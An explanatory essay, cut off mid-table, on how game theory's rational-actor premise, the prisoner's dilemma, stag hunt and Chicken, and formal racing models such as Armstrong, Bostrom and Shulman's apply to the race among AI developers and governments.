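# Game theory, the rational-actor premise and the AI race

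## Game theory, RAND and the argument that no one can slow down

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what other parties choose. Its founders worked out the basic ideas between the late 1920s and about 1960, many of them at Princeton or at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the United States Air Force. Economists, political scientists and biologists have since adopted it. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people use it to explain why companies and governments that see dangers in the technology might keep building it at full speed.

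According to the argument that no one can slow down, a company or country that thinks advanced AI is dangerous still does better by racing. If it slows down and its rivals don't, the technology arrives anyway and someone else controls it. If its rivals slow down too, it can break ranks and pull ahead. The rivals can reason the same way, so everyone races. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, explained why coming first looks so valuable. AI can help make better AI, so whoever automates that work first would in theory get a runaway lead and could out-hack every enemy.

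Raskin was describing this reasoning in order to oppose it. In an episode of the podcast they host, he and his fellow co-founder Tristan Harris reduce it to "if I don't do it, they will". Center for Humane Technology's *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), the page for that episode, treats the slogan as the foundation of game theory, "which holds that cooperation and virtue are irrational". The guest was S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who had made the scholarly version of this criticism a decade earlier in *Prisoners of Reason* (2015). Amadae wrote that in a world construed as a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the theory, "every actor most prefers to sucker everyone else". On this view, cooperation looks hopeless in the argument for racing because the argument starts by assuming the worst of everyone.

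Judging the complaint requires knowing what game theory assumes, because its critics overstate some of its assumptions and its users understate others.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy is a full plan of play that covers whatever the others might do. If each player moves only once, without seeing the others' moves, a strategy is a single choice. A payoff is a number that ranks how much a player wants an outcome. Often only the order matters. In that case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, scoring three outcomes 3, 2 and 1 conveys the same thing as scoring them 7,326, 12.6 and minus a million. The sizes matter once a player has to weigh probabilities.

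The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested accomplices in separate cells. In Amadae's telling, a prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent goes free and the silent one serves ten years. If both stay silent they serve one year each, and if both confess, five. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". In the AI version cooperating means restraint and defecting means racing. With the numbers that textbooks commonly use, where higher is better and each cell gives A's payoff first, the game looks like this:

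| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the "temptation"), 3 for mutual cooperation (the "reward"), 1 for mutual defection (the "punishment") and 0 for cooperating alone (the "sucker's payoff"). Any four payoffs ranked in that order make a prisoner's dilemma.

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had cooperated.

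Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome for the players, and in this game both would be better off if they both cooperated.

The argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. A need not distrust B, or have any view of B at all. Reassurance therefore does not help, because A would still gain 2 by defecting even if it were certain that B would cooperate. Changing the payoffs would help, since a penalty of more than 2 on any player who defects would make cooperation dominant for both. Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century case for government relied on the same kind of penalty, as does an army's practice of shooting deserters.

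### Two small changes to the table

If the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2 and the others stay the same, A should cooperate with a cooperator, because cooperating yields 3 and defecting only 2. Against a defector, A should still defect, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Neither choice is dominant any more. The game is now a stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone.

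A stag hunt has two equilibria in which the players make definite choices, and both players prefer the one where they both cooperate to the one where they both defect. If A puts the chance that B will cooperate at *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* on average and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should cooperate when *p* is above one half. The threshold changes with the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other does, so a hunter should go after the stag only if more than 75 per cent sure that the partner will too.

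Cooperation can therefore fail among players who have no wish to exploit anyone. Soldiers who would all prefer that the whole army stand and fight will still run if each expects the others to, because even a brave soldier may see no point in dying alone. Amadae describes a prisoner of this kind, whom she calls the Assurance Seeker. He would stay silent if he were sure his partner would too, but he confesses because he fears serving ten years alone. She counts this as a different way of reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma. It seems more exact to call it ordinary reasoning about a different game, the stag hunt, because he would rather stay silent with a silent partner than walk free at his partner's expense.

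The other change is to return the temptation payoff to 5 and lower the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to −1. Mutual defection is now the worst outcome for both players. The game is called Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who will swerve. If the other player cooperates, A should still defect, because 5 is better than 3. If the other player defects, A should now cooperate, because 0 is better than −1. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In each, one player defects and the other cooperates, and both players would prefer to be the one who defects.

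Here A should defect only if it thinks the chance of B giving way is above one in three. In another equilibrium, both players randomise, each giving way a third of the time, and they crash in four cases out of nine. Chicken also rewards a player for convincing the other that it cannot stop, but if both players try that, they crash.

For AI, which of the three games applies matters more than any refinement within one of them. "If we don't build it, they will" covers only the column of the table in which the rival races, and leaves out what the speaker would do if the rival stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma the speaker would race anyway, so an agreement needs penalties or some other change in the payoffs. In a stag hunt the speaker would stop too, so it helps if each party can verify that the other is keeping to an agreement. In Chicken the slogan is bad advice even in the column it covers,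 because a player who is sure that its rival will race does best to hold back. Anyone who believes that a race between two developers would probably end in disaster for both, and also that a rival's racing forces them to race, needs to explain why losing the race would be worse than the disaster.

On the podcast, Amadae offered a test, according to the transcript in StationLM's *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026). She asked whether you would cooperate if the other party had already done so. She meant this as a way out of game theory, but game theorists use the same question to distinguish a stag hunt, where a player would cooperate, from a prisoner's dilemma, where a player would not. The claim that game theory makes cooperation irrational is true of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which requires payoffs in a particular order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's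 entry on game theory warns that the prisoner's dilemma, though the most famous game, is not a typical one.

### Consistent, selfish, hostile

People tend to picture a "rational actor" as a cold, greedy adversary. The term combines three logically separate assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the other two.

Consistent preferences are the core of the rational-actor premise. A player can rank the outcomes, can work out which actions are likely to lead to them, and picks the action that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. If it prefers London to Singapore and Singapore to Cairo, it must prefer London to Cairo, and its choices among gambles over the three cities must be consistent too. The premise doesn't specify what the player wants. Many economists go further and define a player's utility as whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about, an approach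 that dates back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. Under this approach, a bee or a firm can be a rational player, and "players maximise their payoffs" is true by definition. No experiment could refute that statement, though experience could still show that the model is little help in predicting what people do.

Game theory does not require self-regarding payoffs, which count only the player's own gain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists money, winning and feeling guilt as possible consequences in a game, and the theory considers only how the players value them. Suppose the numbers in the table are millions of dollars, and each player values a dollar for the other at fifty cents. Defecting on a cooperator is still worth 5, but mutual cooperation is now worth 4.5, cooperating alone 2.5 and mutual defection 1.5, which makes the game Chicken. If each player values the other's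 dollar at more than about 67 cents, cooperating becomes dominant and the dilemma disappears.

A modeller who treats profits as payoffs has assumed selfishness, even without saying so. Amadae's complaint is a strong objection to this habit. She observes that in the usual presentation, the prisoners care only about their own jail time, not about how they get a shorter sentence.

However, unselfishness does not guarantee an escape from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies care only about the safety of humanity, and each is convinced that it is the more careful of the two. Each company's first choice is to lead alone, its second is a joint slowdown, its third is a neck-and-neck race, and its last is for the other company to lead. These preferences create a prisoner's dilemma even though both companies are unselfish, because they disagree about who can be trusted. Concern for others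 removes the dilemma only if the players at least roughly agree about what would be good for those others.

The assumption of opposed interests is the most extreme of the three. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no outcome is better for both sides than another, and they have nothing to negotiate about. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because the payoffs in the table total 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Like the stag hunt and Chicken, it is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Calling the AI race both a zero-sum contest and a prisoner's dilemma is therefore contradictory, since a prisoner's dilemma implies that there is a deal both sides would prefer to the race.

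Conflict can also arise without hostility. Hobbes imagined people who might profit by cheating one another, and argued that this possibility is enough for conflict. If I fear that you may strike first, I have a reason to strike before you, and you can work this out as well as I can.

### From parlour games to Schelling

One of the podcast's hosts said that John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, was trying to formalise games such as chess and poker, in which players don't cooperate, and that the resulting model became the basis for decisions about nuclear weapons. The description of games without cooperation fits von Neumann's earliest result, but not what RAND was working on by 1950.

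That earliest result was the minimax theorem of 1928. It covers two-person zero-sum games, and it solves a puzzle that looks at first as if it could have no solution. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them, unseen. One bridge is safe, one carries a 10 per cent risk of death from falling rocks, and one a 20 per cent risk from cobras. The safe bridge seems the obvious choice, so the pursuer will be there, so the fugitive should take the rocks, but the pursuer can foresee that too, and so on without end. Von Neumann's way out was to let the players randomise. If the fugitive takes the safe bridge about 30 per cent of the time, the rocks 33 per cent and the cobras 37 per cent, he survives with a probability of about 60 per cent wherever the pursuer waits. The pursuer has a mixture of her own, weighted towards the safe bridge, that holds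 him to the same 60 per cent whatever he does. The theorem proves that in every finite game of this kind the most that one side can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other side can hold it. In symbols, where *x* and *y* are the two sides' mixtures and *u* is the first side's expected payoff:

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

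Preparing for the worst is sound advice in a zero-sum game, because the opponent gains from one's losses. In a stag hunt, the same caution would lead everyone to hunt hares, even though they would all do better hunting the stag together.

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built this into a general theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which also gave the method for measuring preferences over gambles. Their treatment of games outside the two-person zero-sum case was much less satisfying. It relied on coalitions whose members could make binding agreements, and handled games in which the total payoff varied by adding a fictitious player whose gains or losses brought the total to zero.

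RAND began as a project of the US Army Air Forces at the Douglas Aircraft Company after the Second World War and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. According to *RAND Corporation*, a history by the operations research society INFORMS, game theory was prominent in RAND's early research, and both von Neumann and Morgenstern were active consultants. Zero-sum games had an obvious appeal to military sponsors, since a duel between a bomber and a fighter is close to being one. Marchionatti (2024), in *The Development of the Theory of Games at Princeton and the Rand*, counts Princeton and RAND as the two major centres of game theory in the two decades after the war.

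Mathematicians in this circle soon broke with the zero-sum framework. In 1950 John Nash, then a doctoral student at Princeton, defined what is now called the Nash equilibrium and proved that every finite game has at least one, provided that players may randomise. His definition requires neither opposed interests nor binding agreements. His dissertation includes a game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma as one of six examples, with no special emphasis. In the same year Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised their own version and had two colleagues play it a hundred times. They were interested in games that are not zero-sum and allow no binding agreements, and they seem to have regarded theirs as a counterexample to the idea that Nash's equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

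Flood printed Nash's comments on a draft as a footnote in his 1952 RAND report. Nash observed, among other things, that if the game repeats with no fixed end, steady cooperation backed by the threat of permanent retaliation is an equilibrium. Albert Tucker, Nash's supervisor, came up with the prison story because he needed something that an audience of psychologists at Stanford could follow.

Two RAND employees introduced the game that critics treat as the emblem of RAND's thinking, and they offered it as evidence against game theory's own idea of a solution. RAND continued to work on non-zero-sum games through the decade. Herman Kahn, later notorious for his calm discussions of thermonuclear war, and his colleague Mann wrote *Game Theory* (1957) for a planned book on military planning. The paper defines its subject as conflict among participants who "do not have identical objectives", a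 much weaker condition than having opposite objectives, and examines non-zero-sum games and games with many players.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had spent a year at RAND, made the change of emphasis explicit in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He placed pure conflict at one end of a scale and pure coordination at the other, and argued that nearly everything of interest in international affairs lies between them, in what he called mixed-motive games. For example, threatening a war that would ruin both sides makes sense only if both want to avoid it, and in a zero-sum game no outcome can ruin both. He was just as interested in how people coordinate without talking. When he asked acquaintances where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had arranged neither, many picked Grand Central Station at noon.

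Schelling also described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he suspects that the other is about to, and knows that the other suspects the same of him. Schelling used this example to explain the fear of surprise attack between nuclear powers.

The extent to which these ideas guided nuclear policy is a separate dispute. Even Amadae (2018), in the hostile account *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, grants that by the 1960s RAND's staff had grown disenchanted with game theory because it had not produced a science of warfare. RAND's tradition included zero-sum games and, from 1950 at the latest, mixed-motive games, so the charge that its staff could imagine only winners and losers is wrong. Amadae's main objection does not depend on that charge, because it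 concerns the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides stand to gain from cooperation but each would still rather cheat.

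## Does the model assume sociopaths?

A player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma will cheat a partner who has just cooperated, even if the two talked beforehand. Most of us would find that alarming in a person. Critics have objected to this kind of player for half a century, first in economics, where he is called *Homo economicus*, and now in arguments about AI.

### Rational fools

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the complaint its classic form in *Rational Fools* (1977). He started from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the "first principle of Economics" is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth thought the real person of his century was "for the most part an impure egoist", but he considered the principle close enough to the truth in war and contract, where he doubted that moral feeling had much force. The case for racing on AI concerns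 the same two activities, since its players are states that fear one another's weapons and companies that fear one another's products.

Sen pointed out that people act for the sake of their families, friends, neighbourhoods and social classes. Edgeworth had missed these middle cases when he argued that people must be egoists because they are not utilitarians, who weigh everyone's interests equally with their own. Sen also explained why economists kept assuming egoism when they half disbelieved it. Since Adam Smith, they had wanted to know whether selfish people, trading freely, could produce an orderly and even a good result. A model that answers this question has to contain selfish people, whether or not real people are selfish. The assumption needs more justification when somebody uses it to predict what a government will do.

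*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's remark that a person who really fitted the model would be "close to being a social moron". Such a person has a single ranking of outcomes, which must represent what he enjoys, what is good for him and what he thinks he should do. In real people these can differ. Someone who likes lamb better than the vegetarian dish may wish he didn't, and may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. Sen uses the word "commitment" for acting on a principle against one's own inclination. He distinguishes it from sympathy, in which another person's suffering makes me unhappy, so helping them also relieves me.

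### A functional psychopath

The American law professor Lynn Stout writes in *How the Dominant Business Paradigm Turns Nice People into Psychopaths* that someone purely rational and purely selfish "is a functional psychopath", because he will lie, steal and even murder whenever it serves his material interests. Newman's *Cultivating Conscience*, a summary of Stout's 2011 book of the same name, reports that Stout found that *Homo economicus* has five of the seven traits that American psychiatrists then used to diagnose antisocial personality disorder.

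Stout's most persuasive evidence comes from the law. Courts make careless people pay for only part of the damage they cause, and the police don't catch every thief, so a purely selfish person would often gain by being careless or stealing. Most people do neither. Stout attributes this to conscience, which she says restrains people so much that a society can get by with weak penalties.

She thought that decent people can act like psychopaths in some settings, not that most people are psychopaths. Her example was the stock market. An investor who gives money to conservation charities may also own shares in an oil company that pollutes. She knows little about the company's daily operations, and moving her savings elsewhere would cost her something and change almost nothing. Everyone around her also repeats that a company exists to maximise shareholder value. The company then comes under pressure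 to put profit above everything else, although few of its owners would want that. On this account, an AI company could behave ruthlessly even if none of its employees or owners were ruthless.

The economist Bryan Caplan went through the same psychiatric checklist in *Is Homo Economicus A Sociopath?* and reached a less damning conclusion. *Homo economicus* feels no remorse, and he commits crimes, deceives people and endangers others whenever he gains from it. But sociopaths are also impulsive, pick pointless fights, risk their own safety and fail to turn up for work, and *Homo economicus* does none of this. He also pays his bills if he would otherwise lose his home loan. Three symptoms are enough for the diagnosis, so Caplan concludes that he counts as a sociopath in a society that rewards predatory behaviour, but is "a model citizen minus remorse" in one that doesn't.

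Caplan's defence therefore depends on enforcement. It works fairly well for a shopkeeper in a country with courts, though Stout would say that courts alone could not keep him honest. It works much less well between states, which no court can force to obey, or between companies whose dangerous work outsiders cannot easily inspect. These are the settings where people talk about an AI race, and in them Caplan and Stout would predict similar behaviour from a purely selfish player but disagree, mainly, about whether the real players are purely selfish.

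### The complaint reaches AI

Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* focuses more on teaching than on diagnosis. One of her examples is a car sale. In the textbook version, the buyer and seller each most want to end up with both the car and the cash, and they trade honestly only because they might be punished for cheating. In the older liberal view of markets, which she traces to Adam Smith, each would be content to trade honestly once sure that the other would. Amadae argues that students who learn the textbook version come to believe that a rational person has no reason to keep promises or play fair.

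In a January 2026 conversation with Harris and Raskin, she extended this to AI. The Center for Humane Technology's written summary, *The World That Game Theory Built*, lists three assumptions she attacks: that scarcity is the source of all value, that strategic competition is human nature, and that there is no alternative.

Amadae argues that much of what people care about isn't scarce. One person's good night's sleep takes nothing from anyone else's, and the same goes for friendship, love and self-respect. This is true, but game theory doesn't deny it. Payoffs rank outcomes, and in a stag hunt both players get their best outcome together. Amadae's answer is that a theorist can always imagine a parent who can save only one of two children from a fire, and infer from the choice how much the parent values each child. But the choice shows only that people can rank terrible outcomes when they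 have to. It doesn't turn love into something people compete for. Her worry makes more sense if it is about institutions that keep forcing people into such choices. Something similar may be happening in AI. Only one company can be first, but all of them would benefit if the technology turned out safe, and an argument that mentions only the lead leaves out this shared benefit.

The claim about human nature is that we evolved to be strategic competitors. Amadae offers a counterexample from her classroom in Helsinki. When she runs the prisoner's dilemma there, the Finnish students cooperate, and those who try to take advantage are more often foreign students. She called these exercises simulations, not experiments, and they are weak evidence. They also don't contradict game theory, because students who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one are playing a stag hunt rather than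 a prisoner's dilemma.

The belief that there is no alternative matters most for AI. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast, the hosts describe a trap in which anyone who calculates will beat anyone who trusts, so everybody has to calculate. Each government then looks for a lead its rivals can never close, and treats regulation at home as a handicap. The hosts' example was a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. Amadae added that developers program AI systems to be strategic rational actors, so the systems will feed the same logic back to the people who rely on them. Harris and Raskin also think such competition selects psychopaths for positions of power. The film-maker Adam Curtis has made a related claim about economists and psychopaths, but only evidence about real people can settle either claim.

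Whether the calculating player wins depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator gets less than he would have by cooperating. "Cooperation is for suckers" follows from the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so using it to show that the AI race must be a prisoner's dilemma is circular.

The hosts' solution also relies on game theory. They believe the film *The Day After* made Ronald Reagan see clearly how bad nuclear war would be, and they hope cooperation would become rational if everyone saw that an AI race ends in something equally bad. This still assumes rational players, who now understand their payoffs. It may also be too hopeful, because if mutual racing becomes catastrophic while racing alone stays attractive, the prisoner's dilemma turns into Chicken, where each side still hopes the other will swerve.

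### Can a payoff hold a conscience?

Game theorists have a standard reply to this. Ken Binmore, a British economist who has defended the theory at length, argues that if players care about what happens to others, the modeller can add this concern to their payoffs. If someone looks at a prisoner's dilemma and says she would cooperate, the payoffs in the table don't match her preferences.

Samuelson's revealed preference approach supports the reply. A nurse who gives away half her salary maximises her utility, as the approach defines it, just as a swindler does.

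Sen had anticipated this defence and found it unconvincing. He agreed that an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant would all appear to maximise their own utility, but only in what he called an "enchanted world of definitions". The theory explains behaviour by preferences that it defines by that same behaviour, so it explains very little. A person who picked *x* over *y* today and *y* over *x* tomorrow would still violate it, but an observer would struggle to tell inconsistency from a taste for variety or a change of mind. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory could never be refuted, some who thought it could be but hadn't been, and some who thought it plainly false.

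Stout likewise objected that once "utility" can include ethical behaviour, the theory becomes a tautology and loses much of its power to predict. Neither of their arguments depends on the meaning of "rational". Sen wrote in *Rational Fools* that the main issue is whether people pursue their own interest in every act, whatever one calls such behaviour.

Sen also doubted that adding other people's welfare to the payoffs is enough. In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* (2005) he credits the economist Gary Becker and others with widening the idea of self-interest, but says they still equate rationality with pursuing it. People sometimes follow rules that don't serve their own goals, even generous ones, because they recognise that others have goals as well. Amadae goes further and thinks game theory cannot represent such rule-following at all, because its players value outcomes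 regardless of how they came about.

The claim that the model assumes sociopaths seems too strong. Each cell of a payoff table represents a pair of choices, one by player A and one by player B, so a modeller who thinks A would hate to break a promise can lower A's payoff wherever A breaks it. An ordinary table leaves out A's view of B's reasons. A might forgive B for racing out of fear but not for racing out of greed, though B's choice is the same in both cases. Theorists have built games in which payoffs depend on beliefs to deal with this, but these are more complicated, and people who cite the AI race rarely have them in mind.

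So the defenders are right about the mathematics. But if payoffs can contain anything, nobody can use game theory to work out whether AI companies must race without first finding out what the companies want.

### What people actually put in the table

In practice, few users of the theory find out what the players value. Most use something easy to measure as the payoff, such as money, years in prison, votes or missiles. This is Amadae's strongest argument, and she has good evidence for it from the textbooks.

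In *Games and Decisions* (1957), one of the first game theory textbooks, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa presented a prisoner's dilemma in dollars and said they were assuming that the dollars reflected the players' preferences. For readers who found this "too gross an abuse of the utility notion", they suggested imagining players who care only about their own expected winnings. Amadae complains that later authors kept using dollars without this warning. Even Binmore, who insists that payoffs can include altruism, tends to use cash or something equally tangible in his examples.

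Her most striking case is a "high-stakes" prisoner's dilemma by the philosopher Richmond Campbell. If both prisoners stay silent, they go free with $1,000 each. If only one confesses, he goes free with $10,000 and the other dies slowly under torture. If both confess, both die quickly but painfully. Campbell wrote that two rational prisoners would confess and die. That follows only if each of them would send a stranger to be tortured for an extra $9,000. Many readers would surely rather walk out together with $1,000 each, and for them the game is a stag hunt. They might still confess out of fear of the torture, but if each were certain that the other would stay silent, both would stay silent and go free.

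Amadae also prints two tables of the Cold War arms race. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, each superpower most wants to be armed while the other is disarmed. In the second, a stag hunt, each most wants both to disarm. The tables differ only in the order of each side's top two outcomes. Counting warheads cannot show which table is correct, because a country that arms out of fear builds the same missiles as one that arms out of greed. Campbell chose the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that each superpower would consider its own superiority a better guarantee of peace than disarmament by both. This is at least an argument about what the players wanted, and it assumes no more ill will than the earlier case of two AI companies that each think they are the more careful one.

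Perhaps people see prisoner's dilemmas everywhere partly because they are easy to draw. Amadae notes that the game theorist Steven Brams found at most two in the stories he analysed from the Hebrew Bible, even though the book contains plenty of treachery.

Modelers of the AI race may be tempted to take the same shortcut and count only market share, revenue and military advantage, because these are easy to rank. Racing then often looks like the dominant strategy. But the people who run the companies may also care about surviving, protecting their reputations and not causing a disaster. A modeler who leaves these motives out of the payoff table has assumed the answer, and so has a critic who fills the table with goodwill.

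### Adding a dislike of inequality

Some economists have tried to put a definite amount of concern for others into the payoffs. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed one of the best-known versions in 1999. They supposed that people dislike unequal results, usually more so when they are the ones who come off worse. If A gets the material payoff *x* and B gets *y*, then A's utility is

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

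Here α measures how much A dislikes each unit by which B is ahead, and β how much A dislikes each unit by which A is ahead. For a selfish player, both are zero.

Take the usual prisoner's dilemma numbers, 5, 3, 1 and 0, as material payoffs. When both players cooperate or both defect, they get the same amount, so the utilities stay at 3 and 1. When one defects on the other, they end up 5 apart. A's utilities are now:

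| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 | −5α |
| **A defects** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5β by defecting, so A prefers to cooperate when β is above 0.4. If B defects, A prefers to defect whatever the values of α and β, because by cooperating A would earn less and would also dislike seeing B get more. If both players have a β above 0.4, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

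A person with a β of 0.5 would give up half a unit for each unit by which this reduced her own lead. This is some way from sainthood, but it is enough for her to keep faith with a cooperator. It doesn't make her trusting. If α is also 0.5, she gets 3 from mutual cooperation, 2.5 from exploiting B, 1 from mutual defection and −2.5 from being exploited. Writing *p* for the chance that B cooperates, she should cooperate when

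3*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*) ≥ 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*)

which works out as *p* ≥ 0.875. She has to be at least 87.5 per cent sure of B. Two such people could easily end up racing each other, although each would prefer a joint slowdown to winning.

Most of her caution comes from α. If she disliked being ahead but didn't mind being behind, she would need to be only 67 per cent sure. A government could plausibly have a large α, since leaders who accept equality with a rival often can't accept inferiority. Such a government would want a great deal of reassurance before it slowed down.

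How players care about each other matters, as well as how much. In the previous section, players who valued each other's dollars at fifty cents ended up in Chicken. An altruist of this kind puts some value on an exploiter's gain, so she may give way even to a defector, which an inequality-averse player never does. Neither is a sociopath, but they need different things from an agreement. The inequality-averse player needs to know that the other side is keeping to it, while two altruists in Chicken have to settle which of them gives way or how to share the burden.

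### How a few hostile players frighten the rest

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that a handful of hostile players can make an arms race certain even if nearly everyone would prefer a joint slowdown.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, and neither knows how inclined the other is to arm. A very small share of possible governments will arm whatever happens. All the others would most prefer that nobody arm, but would rather arm than face an armed rival without weapons. They differ in how much risk they will tolerate before they arm.

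An example with invented numbers shows how the fear spreads. Suppose that 1 per cent of governments always arm. The other 99 per cent are spread evenly, from those that arm at the slightest chance of facing an armed rival to those that arm only when they are practically certain of it. Every government knows these proportions but not where its rival falls. There is at least a 1 per cent chance that the rival will arm, so governments that can't tolerate that risk will arm too. This raises the chance to just under 2 per cent, which leads a few more governments to arm and raises it to just under 3 per cent. The process continues until every government arms. An arms race is therefore the only equilibrium, even though 99 per cent of governments would prefer not to arm if they were sure their rival wouldn't.

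In this model, leaders arm because each fears that the other will arm out of fear. Schelling's householder and burglar were in the same position, and Baliga and Sjöström credit Schelling with the idea. The political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that such spirals happen partly because leaders fail to understand them, but the leaders in this model understand the spiral and still arm.

The result holds only if governments' tolerance for risk varies enough that fear can keep spreading from the less tolerant to the more tolerant. Suppose instead that the 99 per cent who are not hostile are all like the inequality-averse player, who cooperates if she is at least 87.5 per cent sure that her rival will. A 1 per cent chance of a hostile rival is far below the 12.5 per cent she can tolerate, so the fear does not spread, and restraint by all of them is again an equilibrium. (So is racing by all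 of them, as in any stag hunt.) She would have to race regardless of what the others did only if more than one in eight players were hostile. Nobody has measured how much tolerance for risk varies among AI developers or governments, so it is hard to say which case is closer to the truth.

Talking can stop the spiral, which is surprising, since governments can lie freely and each wants its rival disarmed. The game theorist Robert Aumann had argued for this reason that promises are nearly worthless in a stag hunt, because a player who intends to defect will also promise to cooperate. Baliga and Sjöström showed how talk can still help. Suppose there are three types of government. A very tough one always arms, a normal one arms only if it is almost sure that its rival will, and a fairly tough one wants to do whatever its rival does. The very tough and normal governments both talk like doves,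 because they mainly want the rival not to arm. The fairly tough one mainly wants to know what its rival will do, so it talks like a hawk, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the doubt. Fairly tough governments are the ones that spread fear of the few very tough ones to everyone else. Once they have identified themselves, two governments that both talk like doves only have to worry that the other is very tough, and a normal government will accept that small risk without arming. If very tough governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost nothing.

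The historical record of such talks is mixed. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill offered Germany a "naval holiday", a pause in building battleships, and Germany took a hard line. In 1935 Britain signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of its own, which Hitler did not intend to keep. Britain took much the same approach both times, but in 1935 it was dealing with a government of the rare hostile type, which talked like a dove, as the model predicts.

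Baliga and Sjöström add that none of this helps if moving first brings a large advantage, because the game is then more likely to be a true prisoner's dilemma, in which talk is useless. The runaway lead that Raskin described would be such an advantage. If he is right about its size, the trust that he and Amadae recommend will not be enough if the companies want the lead for its own sake, but it could be enough if they want it mainly because they fear who else might have it.

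## Models in which racing is the rational choice

Researchers who model the AI race have mostly accepted Raskin's premise of a runaway lead and asked what rational players would do to get it. Since 2013 they have built several models in which cutting corners on safety is the best response to what the other players do. None of these models requires a player who prefers disaster to a rival's success, and in one of them the players don't reason at all.

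### How much it hurts to lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's level of safety affects the risk, because no other team gets to switch on an AI.

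A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Few models make the adversarial premise so explicit, and anyone who doubts it can lower *e* and see what changes.

The name "enmity" is a little misleading, because a company can have an enmity of 1 without bearing anyone ill will. It only has to care about nothing but its profits and expect to earn nothing if it either loses or causes a disaster. A team that would prefer a disaster to its rival's success would have an enmity above 1, and Armstrong and colleagues leave such teams out. Enmity also depends on how bad the disaster is, because *e* is the loss from being beaten divided by the loss from a disaster. Suppose a company values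 its own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 0.5. If it values the disaster at −900 instead, because its own people would die in it, its enmity drops to 0.05. An enmity close to 1 would therefore be very strange in a firm that fears extinction, though it is ordinary in one that fears only bankruptcy.

The simplest version of the race is one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation at the time, since developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Beating an equally careful rival, rather than losing to it, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. Against this, the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by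 ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*)

with *s* capped at 1. If two teams race and µ is 1, both take full precautions until enmity passes 0.5. At an enmity of 1 they choose a safety level of one half, so the race has an even chance of ending in disaster.

The results change when teams know more. Putting two teams and a µ of 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

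| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
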